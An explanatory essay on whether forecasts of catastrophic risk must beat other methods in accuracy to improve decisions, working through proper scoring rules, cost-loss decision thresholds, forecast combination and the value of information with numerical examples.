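# Must forecasts be more accurate than other methods to improve decisions about catastrophic risk?

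## The two conditions and what they mean

Forecasting here means putting numerical probabilities on future events and then checking them against what happened. Much of its modern form comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to *Professor Philip Tetlock's forecasting research*, by the charitable funder Founders Pledge, he came to the subject through a committee on preventing nuclear war in the early 1980s. Between 1984 and 2003 he ran forecasting tournaments, contests that score many people's forecasts on the same questions. Researchers have since tried to apply forecasting to catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that would kill a large share of humanity. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that includes extinction.

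80,000 Hours' *Forecasting research and implementation*, a guide for people choosing careers, says that forecasting techniques can improve prediction "and by extension" decisions. A common view is that forecasts will improve decisions only if they are more accurate on average than what decision-makers would otherwise use, and only if decision-makers trust them.

### Where a forecast enters a decision

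A health ministry might have to decide whether to spend $3 billion on a vaccine stockpile against a rare and severe influenza pandemic. Suppose the stockpile would last ten years, and would prevent $100 billion of harm if the pandemic came in that time but be wasted otherwise. The ministry's decision threshold, the probability above which protecting against an event is worth its cost, is then a 3% chance of a pandemic within the decade, since 3% of $100 billion is $3 billion.

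Historical records show one such pandemic in the past 500 years. The base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, is therefore 0.2% a year, or about 2% a decade. A ministry with no other information would not buy the vaccine. In this case the 2% is also the baseline, which is what the decision-maker would rely on without the forecast. In a real ministry the baseline might be an epidemiological model or an adviser's hunch, and often nobody has written it down. There is still a baseline, because "all decisions encode predictions", as the essay *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* puts it. Declining to buy the vaccine makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is below 3%.

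Now a forecasting team reports a 5% chance that a pandemic of the defined kind will begin within ten years. This is a probability forecast, meaning a stated chance, from 0 to 100%, that a defined event will happen by a defined date. Its horizon, the time until someone can check it, is ten years. At 5%, the stockpile prevents $5 billion of harm in expectation, and the ministry should buy it. If the team had said 2.5%, the ministry would still have kept its money. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, an experiment in which people chose between paying a cost and risking a loss, similarly distinguishes the "status quo" action, which is best before any forecast arrives, from the "siren" action, which is best only when the forecast implies it.

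The number matters because words are too vague. Tetlock, in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, observes that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. A ministry with a threshold of 3% needs to distinguish 2% from 5%. Prieto (2022) describes how grantmakers at the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) write numerical forecasts such as "I'm 70% confident the grantee will achieve milestone #1 within 1 year", which the foundation later scores.

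### How to measure accuracy

A single pandemic forecast gives us almost nothing to score, so the measures are easier to illustrate with a larger set. Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, each about whether a disease outbreak will occur in a particular region within a year. Outbreaks occur in 10 of the regions.

- Ada gives every region a 10% chance.
- Ben gives 20 regions a 40% chance and the other 80 a 2.5% chance. Eight of the outbreaks fall among his 20 high-risk regions and two among the rest.
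- Cleo picks out the same 20 regions as Ben but gives them 80%, and gives the others 5%.

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that events given 10% happen 10% of the time. Ada is perfectly calibrated, because 10 of the 100 regions she gave 10% had outbreaks. Ben is too, because outbreaks occurred in 8 of the 20 regions he gave 40% and in 2 of the 80 he gave 2.5%. Cleo is not, because only 40% of the regions she gave 80% had outbreaks.

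Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Ada is well calibrated but has no discrimination, because she gives every region the same probability. Ben and Cleo discriminate equally well. Eight of the ten outbreaks fell in the regions they marked as dangerous.

The Brier score combines both qualities in one figure. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 5% pandemic forecast scores 0.05² = 0.0025 if no pandemic comes and 0.95² = 0.9025 if one does. Some authors double the figure, giving a scale from 0 to 2. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The same 5% forecast scores ln 0.95 ≈ −0.05 without a pandemic and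 ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0 with one.

| Forecaster | Calibrated | Discriminates | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | no | 0.090 | −0.325 |
| Ben | yes | yes | 0.068 | −0.228 |
| Cleo | no | yes | 0.100 | −0.311 |

Ben is the most accurate by both scores. Ada is more accurate than Cleo by the Brier score but less accurate by the log score, which gives Cleo relatively more credit for the outbreaks she flagged. Which source is "more accurate" can therefore depend on the choice of score, even when both scores are reasonable.

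Both are proper scores, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance of a pandemic is 5% and reports 5% expects a Brier score of 0.0475. Reporting 1% instead worsens the expected score to 0.0491, and reporting 10% worsens it to 0.05. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for research on AI and forecasting, defines accuracy as performance on a proper score. It notes that such scores combine calibration with informativeness, meaning whether the forecaster gave high probability to events that occurred.

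The Brier and log scores differ most in how they penalize confident errors about rare events. If a forecaster lowers the probability of a pandemic from 5% to 0.1% and the pandemic happens, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.90 to 1.00, while the log score falls from −3.0 to −6.9. If the forecast was 0%, the log score is minus infinity, and no later success can raise the average. For this reason, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend log scoring for existential risks, many of which have probabilities close to zero.

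Karger and colleagues also report a dispute over whether proper scores suit the subject. Underestimating an existential risk is a much worse mistake than overestimating it, and some scholars want scoring rules that reflect this. Karger and colleagues would keep the scores neutral and let policymakers account for the unequal stakes when they choose what to do. The stockpile example divides the work in the same way, with the forecasters supplying the 5% and the ministry supplying the $3 billion and $100 billion figures.

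### The conditions stated

On the common view, forecasting can improve decisions about catastrophic risk only if its forecasts are, in expectation, more accurate than the baseline (the accuracy condition) and decision-makers trust them (the trust condition). Open Philanthropy's programme page *Forecasting* sets two similar goals: more high-quality forecasts on questions that bear on high-stakes decisions, and decision-makers who take them into account.

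"In expectation" means better on average over the questions a decision-maker might face, not better on every question. Ben scores better than Ada on average but worse on 14 of the 100 regions. With rare events, a forecaster can even score better on most questions and still be worse on average. A fourth forecaster who said 0% for every region would score better than Ada on 90 of the 100 questions, but would have a worse average Brier score (0.100) and a log score of minus infinity. This problem is more severe for the ministry's pandemic question. Even if 5% is the right figure and the 2% baseline is too low, there is a 95% chance that no pandemic comes, in which case the baseline gets the better score.

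Average accuracy is also measured over a particular set of questions. Founders Pledge points out that Tetlock's early tournaments used questions with clear criteria for settling them and past cases to draw on, and that some questions about global catastrophe will very likely lack these features. A forecaster's track record, the scored list of their past forecasts, shows how well they did on those questions. It takes separate evidence to show whether they would do as well on a different kind of question.

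Trust here means how much weight a decision-maker gives a forecast when choosing what to do. If the ministry moves a quarter of the way from its own 2% to the forecasters' 5%, its estimate rises to 2.75% and it does not buy. If it moves halfway, its estimate rises to 3.5% and it buys. Trust in this sense may or may not be deserved, since a ministry could give full weight to a charlatan or none to Ben. Some critics think that certain forecasts deserve no weight. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction through AI is so unlike past events that numerical estimates of it lack the justification that legitimate policymaking requires.

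### Necessary and sufficient

The words "only if" make each condition necessary, so the claim is that forecasting cannot improve the decision unless both hold. A sufficient condition would guarantee the improvement. People easily confuse the two, but different evidence counts against each. A case in which a forecast no more accurate than the baseline still improves a decision would show that greater accuracy is not necessary. To show that it is not sufficient, someone would need a case in which a more accurate forecast leaves the decision no better.

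It is easy to find cases where greater accuracy is not sufficient to improve a decision. If the right figure for the pandemic is 2.5%, a trusted forecast of 2.5% is more accurate than the 2% baseline, but the ministry does what it would have done anyway. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) collects examples from ecology and conservation and concludes that ever more accurate forecasts do not guarantee better decisions. It concedes that examples cannot show how common the problem is. The examples also do not show whether greater accuracy is necessary, since a condition can be necessary without being sufficient.

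Karger and colleagues propose a formula in which accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a forecast to be useful. They hypothesise that a forecast's usefulness to policymakers equals its accuracy multiplied by the speed of its delivery, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfectly accurate warning that arrives too late is therefore useless, as is an immediate one with no accuracy. The formula leaves out the relevance of the question and the persuasiveness of the reasoning, which they say a full version would include.

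Their measure of accuracy also sets a lower bar than the accuracy condition does. It counts improvement over an "ignorance prior", which for a yes-or-no question usually means 50%. Answering 50% to all 100 outbreak questions gives a Brier score of 0.25. Cleo's score of 0.100 is far better than that but still worse than the score of Ada, who knows only the base rate. When events are rare, almost any sensible forecast beats the ignorance prior, so beating it is little evidence that a forecast also beats the baseline.

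### Three readings of "beat other methods"

The accuracy condition compares forecasts with other methods, and what the comparison demands depends on what the decision-maker does with the forecast.

On the replacement reading, the forecast takes the place of the baseline. The ministry discards its 2%, uses the team's 5% and perhaps stops consulting its own epidemiologists. This makes the relative accuracy of the two methods important, so a ministry that had relied on Ada would want to know whether Ben scores better. Arguments about superforecasters, generalists chosen for unusually high accuracy in earlier tournaments, often take this form. IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters* says that generalist forecasters can outperform experts, but that the size of the advantage and the fields in which it holds need more research.

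On the addition reading, the ministry keeps its baseline and also consults the forecast. The forecast's value then depends on its added information, meaning the information it provides beyond the baseline. A forecaster who reads the same 500 years of records and reports 2% is exactly as accurate as the baseline and adds nothing, while one who knows that a dangerous strain has begun to spread in poultry may add a lot. IFP leans towards this reading when it says that combining sources can improve decisions, and that forecasting can help government even if it is only somewhat more accurate than experts.

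On this reading, the forecast's value is how much it improves the ministry's decisions. Karger and colleagues call this improvement over business as usual "the ultimate elusive metric". It depends on which options policymakers consider politically feasible, what net benefits they see in each, and how much a change in probability alters their estimate of those benefits. Two ministries could therefore gain quite different amounts from the same 5% forecast.

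Under the efficiency reading, a forecast only has to match the baseline's accuracy at lower cost or greater speed. Suppose an expert panel would need a year and $2 million to reach a figure that a forecasting team could reach in two weeks for $50,000. If the ministry's budget closes in a month, only the team's figure can affect the purchase. Evidence on cost is thinner than evidence on accuracy. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, a review of the tournament literature, notes that Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a large tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, never studied the costs of its methods as rigorously as their accuracy. The same review reports that a three-year tournament at Norway's defence research institute took less than half of one researcher's annual work, most of it spent writing questions. The chief executive of the Forecasting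 Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, writes in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that AI may soon make high-quality forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster.

Forecasts may have to be more accurate than other methods under some of these readings but not others, so defending the accuracy condition under one reading does not defend it under the rest.

Funders and researchers have spent heavily on forecasting, but there is no comparable public record of decisions it has improved. Open Philanthropy's programme page lists 31 grants worth more than $44 million. Critics, including a former top-ranked forecaster in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, ask which decisions got better as a result, and a high accuracy score does not answer that question. *Forecasts and decisions* (Popper, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) argues that where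 uncertainty is too deep for forecasting to work, the measure of merit should be better decisions.

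## What accuracy is worth to a decision

An accurate forecast can be worth little to the person who has to act on it. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a weather forecast's quality, how well it matches what happens, from its value, the benefit decision-makers get from using it. Brier and log scores measure quality. Calculating value requires a model of the decision, and meteorologists have relied on the same simple one since the 1960s.

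### The cost-loss model

Suppose an event may happen in a given period. Protecting against it costs C, whether or not it happens. If it happens and nobody has protected against it, the loss is L.

| | Event happens | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

If the probability of the event is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, while protecting costs C for certain. Protecting is therefore cheaper when pL is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L. This ratio, the decision threshold, was 3% for the ministry's stockpile.

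Protection rarely works completely. If it removes a fraction e of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(eL). A stockpile that prevented half the harm would be worth buying only if the probability of the loss were above 6%.

A decision-maker who knows only the base rate, s, has to do the same thing in every period, so they pay the lesser of C and sL per period. With perfect forecasts, they would protect only when the event was coming and pay sC. The difference between these amounts is the most that any forecast can save. According to a guide by the Australian research centre CAWCR, forecasts capture the largest share of this saving for users whose threshold equals the base rate. Without a forecast, these users would have no reason to prefer one action to the other.

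The threshold for acting against a catastrophe is very low because the loss, L, is so large. Suppose a government values each life at $1 million, and a $1 billion programme would certainly prevent a disaster that kills a billion people. The programme is worth funding if the chance of the disaster is above one in a million. If the programme would prevent only a thousandth of the harm, the threshold rises to one in a thousand.

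Some agencies behave as if their threshold were zero. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) describes transport agencies that treat the roads if there is any chance of precipitation, because the consequences of leaving them untreated are so severe. They do the same thing whether the chance is 5% or 50%, and they would rather have a yes-or-no forecast than a probability.

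A large loss lowers the threshold, but rarity makes it harder for warnings to pay for themselves, because there are so many quiet periods in which to raise a false alarm. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works out the balance. Let H be the share of events that come with a warning and F the share of quiet periods that do. Per period, warnings save sH(L − C) on the events they catch and waste (1 − s)FC on false alarms. Writing r for C/L, they beat never acting only if

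H/F > [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − s)/s].

Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 periods and a warning system catches half of these events. If protection costs 10% of the loss it would prevent (C/L = 10%), the system is worth following only if it raises false alarms in fewer than 0.45% of periods without the event. If C/L is 1%, that limit rises to almost 5%.

Stephenson concludes that as events become vanishingly rare, a useful system must issue warnings much less often than the events occur. This assumes that losses have an upper limit, so C/L cannot keep falling with the base rate. The conclusion does not hold for a catastrophe whose losses are so large that C/L is as small as the base rate.

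### A less accurate forecaster who saves more

Two hypothetical forecasters cover the same 1,000 periods, ten of which contain an event. Forecaster A gives a 100% chance to four of the event periods and 0.6% to the other 996. Forecaster B gives 5% to 200 periods, which include all ten events, and 0% to the other 800. Both are calibrated, since events occur in 6 of A's 996 low-risk periods (0.6%) and in 10 of B's 200 high-risk ones (5%). They differ in what they can tell a decision-maker with certainty, which is when four of the events will come in A's case and 800 periods without an event in B's.

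A is more accurate than B by both of the usual measures. A's Brier score is 0.0060, compared with 0.0095 for B, and its total log score is −36.7, compared with −39.7 for B.

Now suppose that an unprotected event costs 100 and protection costs 2, so the threshold is 2%. Someone who follows A protects in four periods, at a cost of 8, and does nothing in the other 996. Six events strike in those unprotected periods and cost 600, bringing the total to 608. Someone who follows B protects in 200 periods, at a cost of 400, and suffers no losses.

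If protection costs 20, the threshold is 20%. Someone who follows A's forecasts now pays 80 for protection and loses 600, for a total of 680. B's forecasts never reach the threshold, so someone who follows them buys no protection and loses 1,000. The table adds two more cases and shows the totals for people who know only the base rate or have perfect forecasts.

| Cost of protection | Threshold | Base rate only | Following A | Following B | Perfect forecasts |
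|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 500 | 500 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 2% | 1,000 | 608 | 400 | 20 |
| 3 | 3% | 1,000 | 612 | 600 | 30 |
| 20 | 20% | 1,000 | 680 | 1,000 | 200 |

The two forecasters are equally valuable at a threshold of about 3.1%, where 200 rounds of protection cost as much as four rounds and six disasters. Users with lower thresholds do better with B, and users with higher ones do better with A. At a threshold of 0.5%, A is worth nothing, because even A's lowest forecast is high enough to justify protecting. A's follower therefore protects in every period, as they would have done using the base rate alone.

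This example counts against the accuracy condition on the replacement reading. A ministry with a 2% threshold that had relied on A would make better decisions by switching to B, although B is less accurate. A defender could reply that Brier and log scores are the wrong measures for this ministry, and that B is more accurate by a measure suited to a 2% threshold. That would preserve the condition, but "more accurate" would then mean little more than "leads to smaller losses when followed".

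With real weather forecasts, too, the better source depends on the user's threshold. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* compares ensemble forecasts, which use many runs of a model to give probabilities, with a single run, which gives only a yes or no. Even one day ahead, most users gained more from the ensemble. The exceptions were users whose potential loss was about two to five times the cost of protection, which means thresholds of about 20% to 50%.

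### How a score averages over thresholds

A can have a better accuracy score and still do worse at a threshold of 2%, because a proper score combines the results for many thresholds, including ones that no actual user has. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, introduced a method of comparing forecasters that includes all proper scores and all simple choices between two actions as special cases. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, present the mathematics in a form that applies directly to the cost-loss model.

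If L is set at 1, a user whose threshold is θ has C equal to θ. Their avoidable loss is the difference between what they lose and what they would have lost had they known the future. If they protect and no event comes, their avoidable loss is θ. If they do nothing and the event comes, they lose 1 when they could have paid θ, so their avoidable loss is 1 − θ. In the other two cases they made the best choice, and their avoidable loss is zero.

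A weighted average of this avoidable loss over all thresholds is a proper score. Apart from some technicalities, every proper score for yes-or-no events is such an average, and the scores differ only in how they weight the thresholds.

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Suppose the forecast is p and the event does not happen. Everyone with a threshold θ below p has protected needlessly and loses θ. Twice the integral of θ from 0 to p is p², which is the Brier penalty. If the event does happen, everyone with a threshold above p is unprotected and loses 1 − θ. Twice the integral of 1 − θ from p to 1 is (1 − p)², which is again the Brier penalty. The log score weights each threshold by 1/[θ(1 − θ)], which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%.

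A does better than B at about 97% of all thresholds, so A has a much better Brier score. The log score narrows the gap because it gives more weight to low thresholds, but A still scores better. If users' thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 3%, B's average avoidable loss would be a little over half of A's.

Ehm and colleagues propose plotting each forecaster's average avoidable loss against the threshold, which they call a Murphy diagram. Users can find their own threshold on the horizontal axis and see which forecaster would have served them better. The curves for A and B cross at 3.1%. The curves are uncertain when there have been few events, and the diagrams can include confidence bands to show this.

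### When one forecaster is better for every user

If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, no user, whatever their threshold, has a reason to prefer the second. The first forecaster also does at least as well on every proper score. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell found a general condition under which one source of information is at least as useful as another for any decision. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg applied it to probability forecasters in 1983. One forecaster is "sufficient" for another if someone could reproduce the second's forecasts from the first's by relabelling them or adding random noise, without learning anything more about the events. Anyone who knows how to interpret the first forecaster's probabilities can then make decisions at least as well as they could with the second's. If the first forecaster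 is calibrated, users can rely on those probabilities without adjusting them.

In the outbreak example, Ben is sufficient for Ada. If someone shuffled his forecasts so that they no longer showed which regions were at high risk, the best estimate for each region would be their average, 10%, which is Ada's forecast. Every user therefore does at least as well with Ben's forecasts as with Ada's.

Neither A nor B is sufficient for the other. Nobody could use A's forecasts to pick out 800 periods certain to be safe, because A's low-risk group contains six events, and nobody could use B's to pick out four periods certain to contain an event.

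A forecaster can also dominate another by having more information. Ehm and colleagues cite a proof that if two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other does and more, the better-informed one dominates. They add that real forecasts are rarely ideal and that each forecaster may know something the other does not, in which case a user may do better by consulting both.

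Without dominance, accuracy and value can move in opposite directions. According to Doswell and Brooks's *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* (1998), Allan Murphy and Martin Ehrendorfer pointed out in 1987 that one can usually infer a forecast's value from its accuracy only under several simplifying assumptions, because no single measure captures every aspect of accuracy. Doswell and Brooks give the example of a weather service that measures its accuracy by the share of events it forecasts. The service can improve its score by forecasting the event more often, but this leaves a user who mainly suffers from false alarms worse off. That example uses a crude measure, but A and B show a similar conflict with two proper scores.

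A forecast's accuracy sometimes hardly matters because people can't usefully act on it. Doswell and Brooks note that farmers usually get less than an hour's warning of a severe thunderstorm and can do little in that time to save their crops from hail. Their real choice is whether to buy insurance, and for that they need the base rate of hailstorms more than a better forecast.

Many decisions also involve more than two actions and two outcomes. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* considers a fruit grower who can respond in three ways to three possible degrees of cold. In problems with more than two outcomes, a forecast that scores higher on a measure of accuracy is not necessarily more valuable.

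### Scoring forecasts by the decisions they support

Researchers can build a score from the decision itself instead of relying on a general one. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) do this in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*. They write down the loss that each action would cause under each outcome, find the action that would minimise the expected loss if the forecast were right, and score the forecast by the loss that this action actually causes. Any score built this way is proper.

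One study examines how to divide a fixed stock of medical supplies among several places. Its allocation score measures avoidable unmet need, which is need that went unmet because the supplies were in the wrong place.

In one example, a forecaster has 10 units to divide between two places and expects their average needs to be 1 and 4 units. Given the forecaster's probability distributions, the best division is 2 and 8. The needs turn out to be 1 and 10, so the second place is short by 2 units. Total need was 11, so even perfect foresight would have left 1 unit unmet, and the forecast's score is the difference, 1. A forecaster who expected needs of 2 and 8 would have divided the supplies the same way and received the same score. In this decision, mistakes about the overall level of need do no harm as long as the proportions are right.

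Gerding and colleagues then scored real forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions, which research teams had made two weeks ahead for every US state during the Omicron wave of winter 2021–22. They imagined an official using each model's forecasts to divide 15,000 units of supplies among the states, and compared the results with the model's weighted interval score, a standard accuracy measure for forecasts that give ranges. They also tested a rule that ignores forecasts and gives each state a share proportional to its population. The table shows some of the averages over 13 weeks. Lower is better in both columns.

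| Method | Avoidable unmet need | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Sharing by population | 464 | not applicable |
| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | 483 | 87 |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 67 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 594 | 93 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 1,473 | 155 |

The most accurate of the nine models, JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, was fourth best for allocation. COVIDhub-ensemble, which combined the forecasts of many teams, was the only model to beat allocating by population.

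The differences were larger in single weeks. For 3 January 2022, near the peak of the wave, JHUAPL-Bucky was the second most accurate of ten models, but following it would have left 1,358 units of avoidable unmet need. Following CU-select, which ranked fourth, would have left 669. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, but they captured the states' relative needs better. Following JHUAPL-Bucky would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, and too little to Florida and California.

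Over the whole period, accuracy was still a reasonable guide to value, since the same four models ranked highest on both measures, though in a different order. The exercise was also hypothetical. No official divided supplies this way, and the teams did not know they would be scored on allocation. But it does show a problem with the accuracy condition. JHUAPL-SLPHospEns was more accurate than COVIDhub-baseline, a simple model that projects the latest figures forward, and also better for allocation. Yet if the official had been sharing supplies by population, switching to JHUAPL-SLPHospEns would have made the allocation worse. The official could not have learned this from accuracy scores, because the population rule makes no forecasts to score.

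### Whether scores should punish underestimates more

Karger and colleagues describe a dispute over scoring in which opponents of skewed scores say that using improper scores would undermine the field's scientific credibility.

Suppose a tournament used an improper score that multiplied the Brier penalty by ten whenever the event happened. Forecasters who believed the chance of a pandemic was 5% would get their best expected score by reporting about 34%, and those who believed it was 0.5% would report about 5%. If the ministry took the reported 5% at face value, it would spend $3 billion on the stockpile to prevent $500 million of expected harm. Its 3% threshold already accounts for a pandemic costing far more than a stockpile, so using the inflated forecast would count that difference twice. A ministry that knew about the multiplier could work back to the original 0.5%, but then the inflation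 would have achieved nothing.

Karger and colleagues would leave policymakers to account for the unequal stakes, and they think skewed scores would confuse and exasperate forecasters. If policymakers ignored a threat to a billion lives unless its probability was above 1%, an exaggerated forecast might get them to act. Karger and colleagues would still rather teach them why smaller probabilities matter, because distorting the forecasts would damage the researchers' credibility. As a hypothesis to test, they predict that the people most worried about an imminent catastrophe will favor skewed scores most and will insist that their own overestimates are sincere.

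Stephenson shows how a decision-maker can be more cautious without changing the forecasts, by acting at a lower forecast probability. In his example, a damaging freeze occurs on one day in 30, and C/L is 10%. Users who want the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on 8% of the days without a freeze, while those who mainly want to avoid an extremely costly month should accept them on 23%.

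These are good reasons to reject scores that reward misreporting. But a proper score can still penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, as the log score that Karger and colleagues recommend does. If the right figure is 5%, reporting 1% worsens the expected log score about 3.6 times as much as reporting 9%, although both are wrong by four percentage points. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally.

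A tournament on catastrophic risk could go further and put most of the weight on thresholds below 3%. Forecasters would still do best by reporting what they believe, and B would beat A. This score would be a poor test of whether a forecaster can distinguish a 10% chance from a 60% one, so users with high thresholds would need a different score.

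## When a less accurate forecast still helps

A ministry that switched from Ada's outbreak forecasts to Cleo's would get a worse Brier score, 0.100 instead of 0.090. If it averaged the two forecasts, it would assign a 45% chance of an outbreak to each of the 20 regions Cleo picked out and 7.5% to each of the other 80. Its Brier score would be 0.070, better than either forecaster's and almost as good as Ben's 0.068. The average gains Cleo's discrimination and keeps most of Ada's calibration, which the ministry would lose by switching to Cleo alone.

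### The best weight for a worse estimate

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to set the weights. They concluded that the combination can have a lower average squared error than either set alone.

Suppose a ministry's epidemiologists and an outside team each estimate how many hospital beds an influenza wave will fill. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the errors in the better estimate, roughly the size of a typical miss, and σ₂ the same for the worse one. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the ministry gives the worse estimate a weight of w and the better one 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

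(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

This is smallest when

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The best weight on the worse estimate is positive whenever the correlation of the errors, ρ, is less than σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller error to the larger.

If the epidemiologists' typical error is 1,000 beds and the outside team's is 1,500, the ratio of the two is 0.67. A correlation of 0.2 between their errors is well below that, so the outside team qualifies. The table shows the results at different weights.

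| Weight on the worse estimate | Variance of the combined error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 |
| 13% | 0.863 |
| 26% | 0.815 |
| 50% | 0.963 |
| 53% | 1.002 |
| 75% | 1.441 |
| 100% | 2.250 |

The best weight for the outside team's forecast is 26%. Half that weight still brings three-quarters of the benefit, so the ministry loses little by being cautious. Above about 53%, the ministry would do better to ignore the outside team.

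Combining a good estimate with a much worse one can help if their errors tend to go in opposite directions. Economics Network's *Forecast Combination*, a teaching guide, gives an example in which two estimates have error variances of 2 and 12 and their errors have a correlation of −0.6. The worse estimate gets a weight of 25%, and the combined estimate has an error variance of 0.77, compared with 2 for the better estimate alone.

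If the correlation is above the ratio, the best weight on the worse estimate is negative. With error sizes of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.9, that weight is about −64%, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.78. The outside team then tends to make the same mistakes as the epidemiologists, only larger, so the gap between the two estimates is a clue to the error in both. In theory, the worse estimate is useless only when the correlation exactly equals the ratio, though few ministries would be willing to give a forecast negative weight.

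Forecasts of economic growth show the same effect. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, made forecasts from up to 73 separate predictors per country, using data from 1959 to 1999. On average, these forecasts did worse than a benchmark that used only past growth, but combinations of them often beat it.

Sometimes a less accurate forecast can also improve a combination only by offsetting a bias that forecasters could have corrected without it. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, reworked an example from Bates and Granger about the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water industries. Forecasts from a straight-line trend had a total squared error of 263.3, and those from an exponential trend had 84.4. Combining them, with a 16% weight on the straight line, cut the total to 78.8. The straight line was too low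 on average and the exponential trend too high, so their biases partly cancelled. Once Hendry and Clements had corrected each forecast for its own past bias, the exponential trend alone had a total squared error of 77.0, and giving any positive weight to the straight line increased the error.

### Testing whether one forecast already contains another

One forecast "encompasses" another if the best combination of the two gives the other no weight. The other forecast then has no added information. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, describe how to test for this. The researcher collects past forecasts and outcomes, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event, and finds the numbers a, b and c that bring

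a + b × (first forecast) + c × (second forecast)

closest to the outcomes. If c is not clearly different from zero, the first forecast encompasses the second. This is a different question from which forecast is more accurate. Ada's forecasts add nothing to Ben's, but Cleo's, which are less accurate than Ada's by the Brier score, add a lot to Ada's.

Some versions of the test require the weights b and c to add up to 1, or fix b at 1. Clements and Harvey show that the versions can disagree, as they do for forecasters A and B from the cost-loss example. With no restriction, B's weight is 0.61, and the combined forecast is 100% for the four periods when A was certain of an event, 3.1% for the other 196 periods that B flagged, and 0% for the remaining 800. If the weights must add up to 1, B's weight is only 0.06, because giving B more weight would lower A's four correct forecasts of 100% towards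 B's 5%. With only ten events, a researcher could easily fail to distinguish 0.06 from zero and conclude that B adds nothing.

That would be a mistake for some users. At a threshold of 2%, following A alone costs 608 in total, while using the unrestricted combination costs 400. At a threshold of 20%, where B alone is worthless, the combination costs 680, the same as A. *Combining probability forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2011) likewise found that whether one forecast seems to encompass another can depend on the method of combining them.

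A forecaster can add information without knowing anything about the causes of an event. In the 2006 paper's calculations, a rival forecast adds no information to one from a model that includes every relevant factor, however closely the two forecasts are correlated. If the model leaves a factor out, a rival correlated with that factor can add information. For example, a ministry whose model ignored infections in poultry might learn something from a forecaster who only watched egg prices.

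A forecast that passed the encompassing test in the past may fail it later. Hendry and Clements show that after a sudden change in the world, a forecast that used to add nothing may become the better of the two. In one of their simulations of such a change, two models had average squared errors of 6.50 and 4.64, but they missed in opposite directions, so the simple average of their forecasts had an error of only 0.37. In another, both models missed in the same direction, and the average had an error of 5.38, worse than the better model's 4.65. Keeping a second forecast can therefore protect against sudden changes, but only if the two forecasts do not fail in the same way.

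### Why free information should not hurt

Bates and Granger's rule is about squared error, but the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that applies to decisions in general. He showed that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision-maker who updates correctly, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will reveal a better action.

Suppose the health ministry's 2% estimate of the chance of a pandemic reflects uncertainty about whether a dangerous strain is spreading in poultry. There is a one-in-four chance that it is, which would make the chance of a pandemic 5%. Otherwise the chance is 1%. If the ministry decides now, it does not buy the stockpile. If a forecasting team can first tell it whether the strain is spreading, it will buy the stockpile only if the answer is yes. The purchase would then prevent $5 billion of expected harm at a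 cost of $3 billion, an expected net gain of $2 billion. Since there is a one-in-four chance of this happening, the information is worth $500 million.

The proof generalises this. A decision-maker who acts now has to choose one action for every possible result of the inquiry. One who waits can choose the best action for each result. If P(e) is the probability of result e, and U(a, e) is the expected utility of action a given that result, the theorem states that

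Σ P(e) × [max over a of U(a, e)] ≥ max over a of [Σ P(e) × U(a, e)].

The left-hand side cannot be smaller, because someone who waits can still take the same action whatever the result. The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every possible result.

Ramsey had already proved that free information is beneficial in expectation, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published long after his death. Graves extended Good's result to people who learn nothing for certain but still have reason to revise their probabilities, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989).

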